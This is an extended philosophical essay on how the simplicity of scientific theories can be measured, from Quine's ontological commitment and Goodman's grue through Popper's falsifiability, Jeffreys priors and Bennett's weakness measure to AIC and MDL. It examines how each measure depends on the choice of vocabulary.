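The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* describes Willard Van Orman Quine's criterion as the orthodox way to make "what a theory posits" precise. To apply it, one rewrites the theory in logical notation, where claims of existence have the form "there is an x such that …". "There is" is a *quantifier*, and the things that x can stand for are its *domain*. The theory is committed to whatever has to be in the domain for the theory to be true.

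This makes it harder to hide a commitment in loose language, but it leaves open what to put in the domain. Scorzato objects that reformulating a theory can change its domain. For example, let a "shower" be everything neutral that comes out of one beta decay. A physicist can then describe a decay that emits two neutrinos as emitting one shower of the double type. In the language of showers, each of Nolan's rival theories posits one entity per decay, and the theories differ only in the type of shower they posit.

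One can object that a double shower has two parts, which we should also count. But then we may also have to count wholes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman accepted that any two things make up a further thing, even the Eiffel Tower and the Moon. On this rule, two neutrinos amount to three things, and three neutrinos to seven (three single particles, three pairs and one triple). The theory with one neutrino per decay is still the simplest, but the theory with two now has three times as many things per decay instead of twice as many. This ratio matters if scientists have to trade simplicity against fit.

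Some philosophers avoid counting wholes by counting only *fundamental* entities. Jonathan Schaffer calls this principle "the Laser", to distinguish it from Occam's razor. Under this principle, the showers would not add to the total, provided we already know that neutrinos are more fundamental than showers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant object that the principle doesn't match how scientists choose theories.

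Another way to apply Quine's idea is to say that a theory is committed to neutrinos if and only if it entails that neutrinos exist. One theory is then more parsimonious than another if its commitments are a *proper subset* of the other's, meaning that the other theory has all the same commitments and at least one more. This test requires no counting, but it rarely applies, because in most pairs of rival theories each posits something the other doesn't.

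Even where the test applies, its result depends on the available words. Let T1 be the theory that there are atoms but no neutrinos, and T2 the theory that there are both. By the test, T1 is more parsimonious. Now let "lonium" mean an atom in a universe without neutrinos. T1 entails that lonium exists and T2 doesn't, so neither set of commitments contains the other. "Lonium" is obviously artificial, but to exclude it we need a list of acceptable kinds, and Quine's criterion doesn't supply one. With a fixed list, the test satisfies the equivalence condition, because logically equivalent theories entail the same things. But it fails the translation condition, because people with different vocabularies will start from different lists.

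### Egoism, pluralism and the colour of emeralds

People who share a vocabulary can still disagree about what to count. In Sober's example from psychology, *psychological egoism* holds that all our ultimate desires are for some benefit to ourselves, while *motivational pluralism* allows that we also have ultimate desires for the welfare of others. Egoism posits one kind of ultimate desire and pluralism two. Sober suggests that this may be why social scientists often favour egoism, although both theories are consistent with how people behave.

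However, to explain why people help each other, egoism has to assume they believe helping will benefit themselves. Pluralism doesn't need to attribute this belief to them, so it is simpler if we count beliefs about the effects of helping. Both counts are semantic, since desires and beliefs are part of the theories' content. Adding the counts together would require a rule for weighing kinds of desire against beliefs, and neither theory provides one.

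Counting changes also depends on vocabulary. Counting changes of colour favours the hypothesis that emeralds are green, and counting changes of gruler favours the hypothesis that they are grue. If we add the two counts, the hypotheses tie at one change each. We might hope to do better by counting changes in many vocabularies at once, so that the artificial ones cancel out. Suppose we use colour and three versions of gruler, which swap green and blue in 2040, 2050 and 2060, while "grue" in the hypothesis keeps its date of 2050.

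| Changes in | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 | 1 |
| Gruler (2040) | 1 | 2 |
| Gruler (2050) | 1 | 0 |
| Gruler (2060) | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

The green hypothesis has fewer changes, but only because we built the list from colours. Someone who starts with grue and bleen instead, and swaps them in 2040, 2050 and 2060, gets a list on which the grue hypothesis has three changes and the green one has five. So a count of changes over a longer list still depends on the vocabulary used to generate the list.

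### Goodman's calculus of predicates

We can count the concepts that a theory leaves undefined instead of the things in it. Philosophers call these concepts the theory's *ideology*, and Finocchiaro (2020) argues that metaphysicians should put more value on keeping it small. A bare count is too easy to manipulate, because one new word can replace several old ones. Goodman spent years on a calculus to measure how complex a set of undefined concepts is.

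The motive for reducing the number of undefined concepts was to show how the parts of a subject are connected, not to make the theory tidier. As Goodman (1944) explained in *On the simplicity of ideas*, we need to leave a concept undefined only until we find a relationship that lets us define it in terms of the others.

Goodman's calculus assigns a complexity value to a theory's *basis*, which is its set of undefined predicates. Predicates differ in their number of places. "x is heavy" has one, and "x is heavier than y" has two. If we can always replace a basis of kind A with one of kind B, but can't always do the reverse, then B must have the higher value.

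We can replace "x is heavy" with the two-place predicate "x is heavy and y is something else". As long as at least two things exist, we can recover the original by saying that the new predicate holds for some y. But one-place predicates can't in general replace "heavier than", so two-place predicates are more complex. Extra predicates and extra places generally raise the complexity of a basis, while restrictions can lower it. One such restriction is that if x is married to y, then y is married to x.

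Goodman (1950), in *An improvement in the theory of simplicity*, found a problem with the original method of calculation. That method generally gave a basis of two two-place predicates a value of 6. But two such predicates, such as "x is a parent of y" and "z is heavier than w", can be combined into one four-place predicate, "x is a parent of y and z is heavier than w". This has only one "joint" (a link between places that adds to the complexity), so its value was 5. The combined basis got a lower value even though either basis can replace the other. For example, to say that Ann is a parent of Bob with the four-place predicate, we can say that there are some z and w such that Ann is a parent of Bob and z is heavier than w, assuming that something is heavier than something else. Goodman therefore added a second rule, that two kinds of basis should have the same value if each can always replace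 the other, unless there is some indication to the contrary.

This is close to an equivalence condition for vocabularies. Goodman's *New notes on simplicity* (1952) similarly requires putting a basis into a standard form before scoring it, using only predicates that relate different things to each other. For example, "x admires y" would become two predicates, one for admiring oneself and one for admiring somebody else.

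These rules offer some protection against the trivialisation argument. "Everything is F" uses only a single one-place predicate, but nobody can define force or mass in terms of F alone, so F can't adequately replace them. This protection works only if we insist that a theory of mechanics must be able to define force and mass, and someone who thought only in terms of F would see no need for that.

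The calculus gives "green" and "blue" the same value as "grue" and "bleen", because the two pairs have the same form and each can define the other with the help of a date. We therefore have to choose the primitives before we can prefer one hypothesis. As with word counts, choosing colour words favours H1 and choosing gruler words favours H2. Scorzato objects more generally that choosing the primitive predicates amounts to choosing a language. Goodman himself preferred "green" because of the word's past use, not because of the calculus.

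This dependence probably troubled Goodman less than it troubles people who want simplicity to be a guide to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Goodman built systems of definitions to study how they work rather than to reduce everything to a privileged basis. For example, we can define the points of space as certain sets of straight lines or as sets of certain concentric spheres. Goodman considered both definitions accurate because both preserve the relations between points.

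A measure of simplicity also depends on which features of a predicate are scored. Suppes (1956), in *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity*, complained that Goodman's classification doesn't mention binary operations. The three-place predicate "x plus y equals z" expresses such an operation, because any two numbers have exactly one sum. Suppes thought that expressing a binary operation was one of the most important properties a three-place predicate could have.

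### One cause or two

The best way to defend counting is to give up on a universal rule and look at cases where everyone already agrees on what to count. Sober describes two students, Al and Beth, who both think that there is a sailboat with a red sail on the lake outside their seminar room. They may have been looking at the same object (the common-cause hypothesis, COM) or at two different ones (the separate-cause hypothesis, SEP). COM posits one cause and SEP posits two, and nobody is likely to dispute this count.

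Sober then connects the count to *likelihood*, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observations. Let c be the probability that an object on the lake is a red-sailed boat. If Al is looking at such a boat, the probability that Al forms the belief is a, and if Al is looking at something else it is m. For Beth the corresponding probabilities are b and n. The likelihoods are:

COM: cab + (1 − c)mn

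SEP: [ca + (1 − c)m] × [cb + (1 − c)n]

The first exceeds the second by c(1 − c)(a − m)(b − n). So COM has the higher likelihood if c is neither 0 nor 1 and red-sailed boats make both students more likely to form the belief. For example, let c be 0.1, a and b 0.9, and m and n 0.01. The likelihoods are then about 0.081 and 0.0098, so COM makes the matching beliefs about eight times as probable, mainly because SEP usually needs two red-sailed boats to explain them, while COM needs only one.

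This argument assumes, for example, that Al and Beth have not talked about the boat and that what Al sees does not depend on whether Beth is looking at the same thing. If Beth were less likely to form the belief when looking at a red-sailed boat, SEP would have the higher likelihood, although it would still posit more causes.

A higher likelihood also doesn't guarantee that COM is more probable overall. If there are r objects on the lake and each student picks one at random, the probability that they pick the same one is 1/r. COM is then more probable than SEP only if its likelihood is more than r − 1 times that of SEP. With the numbers above, this is true only if there are nine or fewer objects.

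Sober finds the same pattern in evolutionary biology. Many species of mammals have hair, and biologists prefer to explain this by a common ancestor with hair rather than by hair evolving separately in each lineage. Likelihoods justify this preference if a descendant is more likely to have hair when its ancestor had hair than when its ancestor didn't. Hair need not be more likely to persist than to disappear, so biologists don't have to assume that evolutionary change is improbable.

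These examples meet the discrimination condition, but counting causes requires agreement about what a single cause is. Someone could describe the two objects in SEP as one cause, "the state of the pair", which has four possible values and influences both students. SEP would then also posit one cause, but its likelihood would still be about 0.0098 because the new description expresses the same proposition. In this example, the likelihoods satisfy the translation condition, but the number of causes doesn't.

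Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that redescription can change a causal structure much more thoroughly. Suppose that a quantity A influences a quantity B, so that B equals 3A plus random noise. We can replace A and B with C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B without losing information, because A = (2C − D)/3 and B = (2D − C)/3. But once the system has settled down, C and D depend on each other. A diagram with an arrow for each influence therefore has one arrow between A and B, but two between C and D.

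An experimenter can change A and see what happens to B, but this may not settle which description is right. Spirtes considers a similar example in which the original quantities are the positions of two separate particles. Changing one of the mixed quantities while holding the other fixed would require moving both particles at the same moment in a coordinated way, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to do this reliably. That seems a good reason to prefer the original positions, but it doesn't apply to quantities such as inflation and GDP, which don't occupy separate places. Medical researchers once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks, but later found that they had been adding together two kinds of cholesterol, one that causes heart attacks and one that prevents them.

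Even when the variables are agreed, there may be more than one thing to minimise. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's *structural simplicity*, which concerns its pattern of causal dependence, from a second kind, in which one model is simpler than another if it allows only a subset of the possibilities the other allows under interventions. Removing arrows can make a model structurally simpler but less simple in the second sense.

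In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models and asks whether a preference for simpler causal systems could help to select the variables. In the example with A and B, this preference would favour A and B over C and D because they need fewer arrows. But we could also keep A and replace B with E = B − 3A. Once the system has settled, E is just the noise in B, and there is no arrow between A and E. We can redescribe every linear system without feedback in this way, using its noise terms as the variables. If each theory may use the variables that minimise its arrows, all such systems have zero arrows and are equally simple by this measure.

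## Content and probability as measures of simplicity

We can also measure a theory's simplicity by its *content*, which is how much it rules out, rather than by how much it posits. In the room with a lamp and a fan, "both on or both off" rules out two of the four possible states, and "both off" rules out three. Content depends only on the proposition, so logically equivalent sentences have the same content. Several philosophers have argued that the simpler theory is the one with more content. This gives the expected result that a straight-line hypothesis is simpler than a parabolic one, even though "simple" may suggest claiming little.

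### Falsifiability

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, equated a theory's simplicity with its falsifiability, meaning how easily observations could refute it. Two points fix a straight line, so a third can refute the hypothesis that the data lie on some straight line. Three points fix a parabola of the form y = a + bx + cx², so a fourth is needed to refute the hypothesis that the data lie on some such parabola. The straight-line hypothesis is simpler because fewer observations are enough to refute it.

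Sometimes we can compare falsifiability without counting. "All planets move in circles" entails "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special case of an ellipse. So any orbit that refutes the second hypothesis also refutes the first, but not the other way round. This method fails when neither hypothesis entails the other, as with circles and parabolas. For these cases Popper defined the *dimension* of a theory as the number d such that no d observations can contradict it but some d + 1 can. Circles have dimension 3, parabolas 4 and ellipses 5. (These parabolas can point in any direction. Those of the form y = a + bx + cx² all have a vertical axis, so their dimension is only 3.)

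For families of curves like these, the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. Popper's ranking therefore agrees with the common practice of counting parameters, but he also argues that the count matters because simpler theories tell us more and are easier to test. He thought that Kepler succeeded partly because he started with circles, which the data could clearly refute. Kargopoulos (1992), in *On the Simplicity of Curve Hypotheses*, praises Popper's theory for linking a clear criterion to a justification, but notes that it applies clearly only to hypotheses about curves.

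Even for curves, having few parameters doesn't guarantee high falsifiability. The family y = sin(ax) has one parameter, but its curves oscillate very fast when a is large. If measurements have any margin of error, then for almost any choice of x-values and any readings between −1 and 1, some curve in the family passes within that margin of every reading. Counting parameters would make this family simpler than the straight lines, even though it can fit any number of such readings within the margin of error.

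Machine-learning theorists use a related number, the *VC dimension*, for hypotheses that sort points into two classes. It is the largest number of points that a family of hypotheses can sort in every possible way. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) compares it with Popper's dimension for flat boundaries that divide an n-dimensional space in two. The VC dimension is n + 1, but Popper's dimension is 2 for every n, because three points on a line refute every flat boundary if the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. Popper's scientist looks for the most damaging test, while the VC dimension is meant for data that arrive at random. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows that some families are always falsifiable in Popper's sense but have an infinite VC dimension.

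### What counts as one observation

To calculate a theory's dimension, we need to know what counts as a single observation. We can split "there is a glass of water here" into "there is a glass of fluid here" and "there is water here". Popper saw no natural end to this, because people can always define new terms that allow a further split. One could stipulate a list of atomic statements, but Popper thought this would restrict scientists too much, since they change their language with every new theory. He also thought that science has no naturally atomic predicates. Even "blue" is complex for a physicist explaining the colour of the sky.

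Popper's solution was to treat statements as atomic only relative to a template, such as "the pointer of the instrument at … lies between the marks … and …". Every statement that fills in the blanks counts as one observation, and a conjunction of three such statements counts as three. He accepted that the choice of template is arbitrary.

That choice can affect the ranking. Suppose one hypothesis is that a trolley moves at a constant speed (x = a + bt), and another is that it has a constant acceleration (x = a + bt + ct²). If each observation gives the trolley's position at one time, refuting the first hypothesis takes at least three observations, and refuting the second takes at least four. If an instrument shows both position and speed, and the template reports them together, two observations can refute either hypothesis, so the hypotheses tie. Popper's formal definition has extra conditions,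 intended to exclude templates that bundle simpler observations. Under those conditions, the constant-acceleration hypothesis has no dimension with the second template, so the two hypotheses cannot be ranked, even as equals.

Popper also held that a theory determines which statements are atomic relative to it. This gives some guidance for a single theory, but comparing two rival theories requires a template that suits both, and their supporters may not agree on one.

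The emeralds create a different problem for Popper's measure, which doesn't distinguish H1 (all emeralds are green) from H2 (all emeralds are grue). One observation can refute either hypothesis, so both have dimension 0. Reporting grulers instead of colours doesn't change this, because "grue in 2060" is just another way to report "blue in 2060". More generally, relabelling the observations one for one never changes a dimension, so Popper's measure satisfies the translation condition for swaps like green and grue.

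Popper had another way to separate theories with the same dimension. Straight lines and circles through a given point both have dimension 2, for example. He distinguished a *formal* reduction in dimension, which restricts the shape of a curve, from a *material* one, which refers to a particular point. Moving the coordinates can break a material restriction but not a formal one.

This seems to count against H2, which refers to a particular date. If we shift the whole colour history of emeralds by ten years, H1 stays the same and H2 becomes a different hypothesis. Shifting their gruler history instead reverses this result. To use this test, we first need to know whether to shift colours or grulers.

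### Counting models

We can also measure content by counting the possibilities that a theory excludes. Here, a *model* is one complete way to apply a vocabulary to a set of objects. McAllister quotes S. F. Barker's argument that a simpler system has more content because it excludes more possible models. It therefore runs a greater risk of contradicting the evidence, and deserves more credit if it survives testing.

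In the 1950s John Kemeny developed a measure based on the share of models in which a sentence is true. Popper found it very stimulating but pointed out that its language can't include ordinary arithmetic. The measure relies on counting finite models, and arithmetic has none, because every number has a successor.

Suppose there are n emeralds, each with one colour until 2050 and one colour after that. With only the words "green" and "blue", each emerald has four possible histories, so there are 4ⁿ models. H1 and H2 each allow one model, so they tie. They also tie in the vocabulary of grulers, because it describes the same 4ⁿ models in other words. But the count changes if the vocabulary distinguishes more shades.

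| Vocabulary | Models of H1 | Models of H2 | Hypothesis with more content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, blue | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Green, light blue, dark blue | 1 | 2ⁿ | H1 |
| Light green, dark green, blue | 4ⁿ | 2ⁿ | H2 |

In the last row, H1 allows each emerald two shades in each period, while H2 allows two shades before 2050 and only one after. With ten emeralds, H1 has 1,048,576 models and H2 has 1,024. Neither hypothesis has changed, but the finer vocabulary divides some possibilities more than others. Although counting models is a semantic measure for a fixed vocabulary, adding a distinction between two greens makes the grue hypothesis "simpler".

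### Content relative to a question

In his 1975 book *Simplicity*, Sober defined content relative to a question. Roughly, a theory is simpler if we need less additional information to answer the question with it. As McAllister quotes him, the more informative our claims are, the less we need to find out about the special details of an individual before we can state its properties.

This account can separate H1 from H2. If we ask what colour a particular emerald is, H1 alone gives the answer, while H2 gives it only if we also know the date. The reverse is true if we ask which gruler the emerald has. Switching to the other vocabulary doesn't change the ranking for a given question, but which hypothesis is simpler now depends on the question we choose.

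Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, defends a similar view and accepts this consequence. He measures complexity by the number of steps a person needs to get from a hypothesis to the data they care about. A short symbol doesn't make a hypothesis simpler if the person still has to unpack it before using it. Harman thinks we prefer the green hypothesis because we normally want to know whether things are green or blue, not whether they are grue or bleen. He doesn't regard this preference as wishful thinking, because it depends on which questions we want to answer, not on which answers we want to be true. He leaves open why hypotheses that suit our interests should be more likely to be true.

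Priest (1976), in *Gruesome Simplicity*, raises a similar problem for curves, where a change of variables can have the same effect as "grue". The variables needn't be artificial. Suppose a square crystal has sides of 1 mm after one hour and 3 mm after two. A scientist who records side length draws a straight line through the two readings and predicts sides of 5 mm after three hours. A colleague who records area has readings of 1 and 9 square millimetres. A straight line through those gives 17 square millimetres after three hours, and therefore sides of about 4.1 mm.

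Both scientists chose the simplest curve through the same data, but they disagree about how the crystal's size changes. If we count readings as the additional information, Sober's account rates their hypotheses as equally simple, because each needs two readings to determine all later sizes, whether the question concerns lengths or areas.

### Lines, parabolas and Jeffreys's postulate

Even with the variables fixed, content and simplicity can seem to pull apart. Sober compares two families of curves:

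- (LIN) y = a + bx
- (PAR) y = a + bx + cx²

LIN is simpler if simplicity means having few adjustable parameters. But LIN is equivalent to PAR plus the assumption that c = 0, so PAR is simpler if simplicity means making few assumptions.

LIN also can't be more probable than PAR, because every straight line is a member of PAR. Popper welcomed this result because he thought scientists should look for bold theories that survive severe tests, and that such theories start out improbable.

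In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities. They thought that scientists could learn from experience only if the possible laws had positive prior probabilities. There are infinitely many such laws, so if they all had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1. But if we list the laws in order of increasing complexity, we can give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on.

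Jeffreys later suggested a formula, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for the prior probability of a law written as a differential equation. The prior is 2^−k, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. LIN becomes y″ = 0, which has order 2, degree 1 and a single coefficient of 1, so k is 4 and the prior is 1/16. PAR becomes y‴ = 0, so k is 5 and the prior is 1/32. The formula needs a standard way to write equations, because 2y″ = 0 expresses the same law as y″ = 0 but has a higher k.

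Popper objected that this assignment contradicts the axioms of probability. LIN entails PAR, so it can't have a prior of 1/16 if PAR has a prior of 1/32. The usual reply is to replace PAR with PAR′, which adds the condition that c is not zero. LIN and PAR′ then have no members in common, and the axioms allow LIN to be more probable.

Sober grants that this is consistent but finds it implausible. If someone drops a very sharp dart onto a line a mile long, we wouldn't expect it to land exactly at the beginning rather than at any other point. Similarly, he sees no reason why c should be more likely to equal zero than any other value.

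Popper had already answered the same reply with an example about orbits. He took the hypothesis that planets move in non-circular ellipses to be more probable than the hypothesis that they move in circles, because there are more ways for it to be true. To apply this argument to curves, suppose that a, b and c can each take ten values, one of which is zero. LIN then has 100 members and PAR′ has 900, so if all the curves are equally probable, PAR′ is nine times as probable as LIN.

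These arguments assume that we should spread probability evenly over the values of c. Fleig-Goldstein, in seminar notes on Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, suggests that Sober's objection therefore begs the question. Someone who thinks coefficients in nature are often exactly zero can consistently give c = 0 a probability of one half. But then LIN's high probability comes from a belief about nature, not from LIN's content or the rules of probability.

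Popper made a further objection to counting parameters. The laws y = ax, y = ax², y = ax³ and so on all have one parameter. If each had the same positive prior, the total would again exceed 1, so Jeffreys needs some other way to rank them. Giving lower priors to laws with larger exponents would make the ranking depend on the choice of variables. If z stands for x³, the law y = ax³ becomes y = az.

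### Adding an irrelevant claim

If simplicity were just content, we could make any theory simpler by adding an unrelated claim to it. Fleig-Goldstein's example is the hypothesis that a relation is quadratic *and* that Jeffreys's middle name was Geoffrey. This has more content than the quadratic hypothesis alone, is less probable and is easier to refute, but nobody would call it simpler.

The effect on Popper's dimension depends on what counts as an observation. If observations can include entries in a register of births, a single entry could refute the longer hypothesis, so its dimension falls from 3 to 0 and it ranks as simpler than LIN. If only points on the graph count, the claim about Jeffreys has no effect and the dimension remains 3. The second result is more sensible, but it comes from the restriction on observations, not from falsifiability itself.

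In notes added in 1972, Popper restricted comparisons of testability to theories that address at least some of the same problems, and said that ad hoc hypotheses can't be compared in this way. He had already introduced a separate "requirement of simplicity" in a 1963 book. He would hardly have needed this requirement if falsifiability had fully captured simplicity. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) argues that making the requirement a permanent rule of science amounts to assuming that no ad hoc theory is true of the universe.

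### Where the probabilities come from

Sober classes every probability-based measure of simplicity as semantic, and such measures satisfy the equivalence condition. But they need a rule for choosing the probabilities, and that rule may favour one vocabulary.

A common rule is to treat all values of an unknown quantity as equally probable. Suppose a bent coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads. If we spread probability evenly over θ from 0 to 1, the probability that θ is below 1/2 is 1/2. But we could equally well describe the coin by θ², the chance that two independent tosses both land heads. Since θ is below 1/2 exactly when θ² is below 1/4, spreading probability evenly over θ² gives the same proposition a probability of 1/4.

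This can also reverse a ranking. Popper considered defining a proposition's content as 1 minus its probability. On that definition, the less probable claim in each row of this table has more content.

| Rule | Probability that θ < 0.5 | Probability that θ > 0.6 | Claim with more content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over θ | 0.50 | 0.40 | θ > 0.6 |
| Spread evenly over θ² | 0.25 | 0.64 | θ < 0.5 |

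Someone who starts with the first distribution can translate it into a distribution over θ² that isn't even, and will still find that θ has a probability of 1/2 of being below 1/2. So the distribution satisfies the equivalence condition, but the rule "spread probability evenly" fails the translation condition. (Jeffreys later found a rule for such parameters, based on a quantity called Fisher information, that gives the same result for θ and θ².)

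We can sometimes get the probabilities from observed frequencies. In the example of Al and Beth, who both think they see a red-sailed boat, we could find out how often two people looking at a lake look at the same object. Sober doubts that we can do this for most scientific laws, since we can't observe how often they hold across universes. Solomonoff's prior doesn't need frequencies but depends on the choice of machine. A scientist can also use personal degrees of belief, but then the measure may only reflect which theories the scientist already found plausible.

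### Preferring the weakest hypothesis

In artificial intelligence research, Bennett (2024) reverses Popper's advice. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* argues that a learner should choose the *weakest* hypothesis that works, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open, rather than the shortest.

Bennett starts with a set of possible states of the world. A *fact* is the set of states in which it holds. A *vocabulary* is any selection of facts, and a *statement* is a collection of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold together. The *completions* of a statement are all the statements that contain its facts, including the statement itself. A statement's weakness is the number of its completions, and its length is the number of facts in it.

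For example, suppose there are four states and the vocabulary has two facts. Fact a holds in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact b holds in states 1, 3 and 4. The statement {a} has two completions, {a} and {a, b}. The statement {a, b} is longer, and it is also stronger because it has only one completion.

A *task* consists of inputs and the correct outputs for them. A hypothesis is correct for a task if, given the inputs, it allows exactly the correct outputs, so a learner can't choose a hypothesis that allows everything. The learner sees only part of a task and succeeds if the chosen hypothesis is also correct for the whole task. Bennett showed in earlier work that if all tasks are equally probable, choosing the weakest correct hypothesis maximises the chance of success, while choosing the shortest doesn't.

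That work also included an experiment with binary arithmetic, in which a program learned from some of the correct answers and had to infer the rest. Bennett reports that choosing weak hypotheses instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500%. (The original 2023 paper gives the result as 1.1 to 5 times the rate, an improvement of 10–400%.) Binary arithmetic is very different from choosing between theories of gravity, but the result shows that the shortest hypothesis doesn't always generalise best.

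As defined, weakness fails the equivalence condition. Suppose we add a fact c, which holds in states 1 and 4. The statements {c} and {a, b} are then true in the same states, but {c} has four completions and {a, b} has two. Bennett's later argument treats such statements as equivalent, so the intended completions may be all the statements that *imply* the original one. With that change, {c} and {a, b} have five completions each.

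Weakness still depends on the vocabulary. In the original vocabulary, {a} and {b} are equally weak. If we add a fact that holds only in state 2, {a} gains completions but {b} doesn't, because the new fact is incompatible with b. If we instead add a fact that holds only in state 3, {b} becomes weaker than {a}. The shades of green and blue changed the count of models in the same way. The assumption that all tasks are equally probable also depends on the vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which tasks are possible.

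Bennett considers a vocabulary that contains every possible fact. A single fact can then express any statement, so all hypotheses have the same minimum length, much as in the trivialisation argument. Bennett calls complexity an illusion in this sense. Weakness can still distinguish between hypotheses because, with the change above, it depends only on how many states a hypothesis allows. But H1 and H2 would tie if they allowed equally many states.

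Popper and Bennett give opposite advice partly because they have different aims. Popper wanted hypotheses that scientists could quickly eliminate if they were false, while Bennett wants hypotheses that are likely to succeed on new cases. Weakness rightly penalises irrelevant additions, such as a claim about Jeffreys's middle name, because they make a hypothesis stronger. But if LIN and PAR are both correct for the observed part of a task, weakness favours PAR, although scientists usually consider LIN simpler.

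Bennett also proposes an explanation for why short hypotheses often generalise well in practice. Engineers design programming languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours organisms that can adapt to new situations. Both processes should produce vocabularies in which weak, widely useful constraints have short expressions. Shortness would then correlate with success without causing it. Bennett argues for this explanation but doesn't test it. If it is right, we have some reason to trust short hypotheses in a vocabulary that developed in one of these ways, but not in a newly invented one.

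## Measures for families of curves that survive a change of parameters

Spreading probability evenly over a coin's chance of heads, θ, gives different results from spreading it evenly over θ². Statisticians have measures of simplicity that avoid this problem, and these are the most exact candidates for a semantic measure. They apply to a set of probability distributions, called a family, rather than to the equation that names it. The family of all coins contains one distribution for every possible chance of heads, and these distributions are the same whether we label them by θ or by θ². A family of curves becomes a family of distributions once we add an assumption about errors, for example that readings scatter around the true curve in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

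### What Akaike's penalty counts

AIC scores a family by the log-likelihood of its best-fitting member minus *k*, the number of adjustable parameters. Hirotugu Akaike derived this penalty from a goal that Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober later called *predictive accuracy*. Suppose we fit a family to one set of data and use the best-fitting member to predict a second set from the same source. The family's predictive accuracy is the log-likelihood of the second set, averaged over many repetitions.

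The fit to the first set of data overestimates how well the best-fitting member of the family will fit a second set. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, trace the error to using the same data to select that member and to test it. If the readings come from a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, for example, the best-fitting mean is the average of the readings. It scores, on average, 1/2 better than the true mean on the first set and 1/2 worse on the second, so the average overestimate for this one-parameter family is 1. Akaike showed that in large samples the average overestimate for a family with *k* parameters is generally *k*, so subtracting *k* from the fit corrects for it.

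Rewriting the equation in different parameters need not change the overestimate. If we write the unknown mean as *a* + *b*, the equation has two adjustable letters, but the best-fitting distribution is the same as before and the overestimate is still 1. The same is true if we replace the mean by its cube. Akaike's theorem uses the number of independent directions in which the best-fitting distribution can vary with the noise, which usually equals the number of adjustable letters.

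### DeVito's charge and Forster's reply

Scott DeVito argued in 1997 that *k*, the number of adjustable parameters, is a matter of convention. Larski (2012) reconstructs the dispute in *The Problem of Model Selection and Scientific Realism*. DeVito's first example was grue. In the language of colours, only "all emeralds are grue" mentions a date, and "all emeralds are green" does not. DeVito counted the date as an adjustable parameter, so AIC would favour green. In the language of grulers, only the green hypothesis mentions a date, so AIC would favour grue.

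Forster replied in 1999 that neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter. A parameter is adjustable if changing its value picks out another member of the same family, and here each family has only one member. The date is part of the definition of "grue", and nobody estimates it from data. Both hypotheses therefore have a *k* of 0 in both languages, and AIC can't distinguish between them. Forster also considered a version in which the date is unknown and must be estimated. AIC doesn't help there either, because every future date fits the observed emeralds equally well, so no single member fits best.

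DeVito's second example was a change of coordinates that seems to turn straight lines into parabolas and parabolas into straight lines. Forster answered that no one-to-one transformation can swap the two entire families. For example, suppose one scientist records *y* and another records *w* = *y* + *x*². The straight lines *y* = *a* + *bx* become *w* = *a* + *bx* + *x*². These are parabolas, but the coefficient of *x*² is always 1, so the family still has two adjustable parameters. The parabolas *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² become *w* = *a* + *bx* + (*c* + 1)*x*², which is again the family of all parabolas, with three adjustable parameters. The first family is part of the second both before and after the change.

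Forster is right that *k* doesn't depend on how a given family is described, so AIC satisfies the equivalence condition. DeVito is right that AIC gives no reason to prefer green to grue, and Forster agrees. But DeVito also claimed that there is no a priori way to find the right family for a given hypothesis, and Forster's reply doesn't refute this. The scientist who records *w* will naturally begin with the straight lines *w* = *a* + *bx*, which to the other scientist are the parabolas *y* = *a* + *bx* − *x*². AIC gives this family the same *k* of 2 as the straight lines *y* = *a* + *bx*, and its theorem doesn't explain why either scientist should start with one family rather than the other.

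### Counting the data that a family can fit

A second measure comes from the *minimum description length* principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from the idea that the best family allows the shortest description of the data. In its modern form, MDL penalises a family for the variety of data it can fit. For each possible set of data, we find the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives to it. The penalty is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities.

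Two tosses of a coin have four possible results. If the family contains coins of every bias, the coin that best fits two heads gives that result a probability of 1, and the coin that best fits two tails does the same for two tails. For each of the two mixed results, the best-fitting coin is a fair one, which gives that result a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, so the penalty is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 nats. A family with only one coin has a sum of 1, because the probabilities of the four results add up to 1, so its penalty is 0. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the results, so the penalty stays the same when the family's parameters are changed.

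The sum is hard to calculate for most families. For large samples, a standard approximation to the penalty is

(*k*/2) ln(*n*/2π) + ln ∫ √det *I*(θ) dθ.

Here *n* is the number of observations, and *I*(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how easily a single observation can distinguish θ from nearby values. With one parameter,

*I*(θ) = the expected value of [d ln *p*(*x*|θ)/dθ]²,

where *p*(*x*|θ) is the probability of the observation *x*. With several parameters, *I*(θ) is a matrix. Its entry for a pair of parameters is the expected product of the two derivatives, and "det" stands for its determinant.

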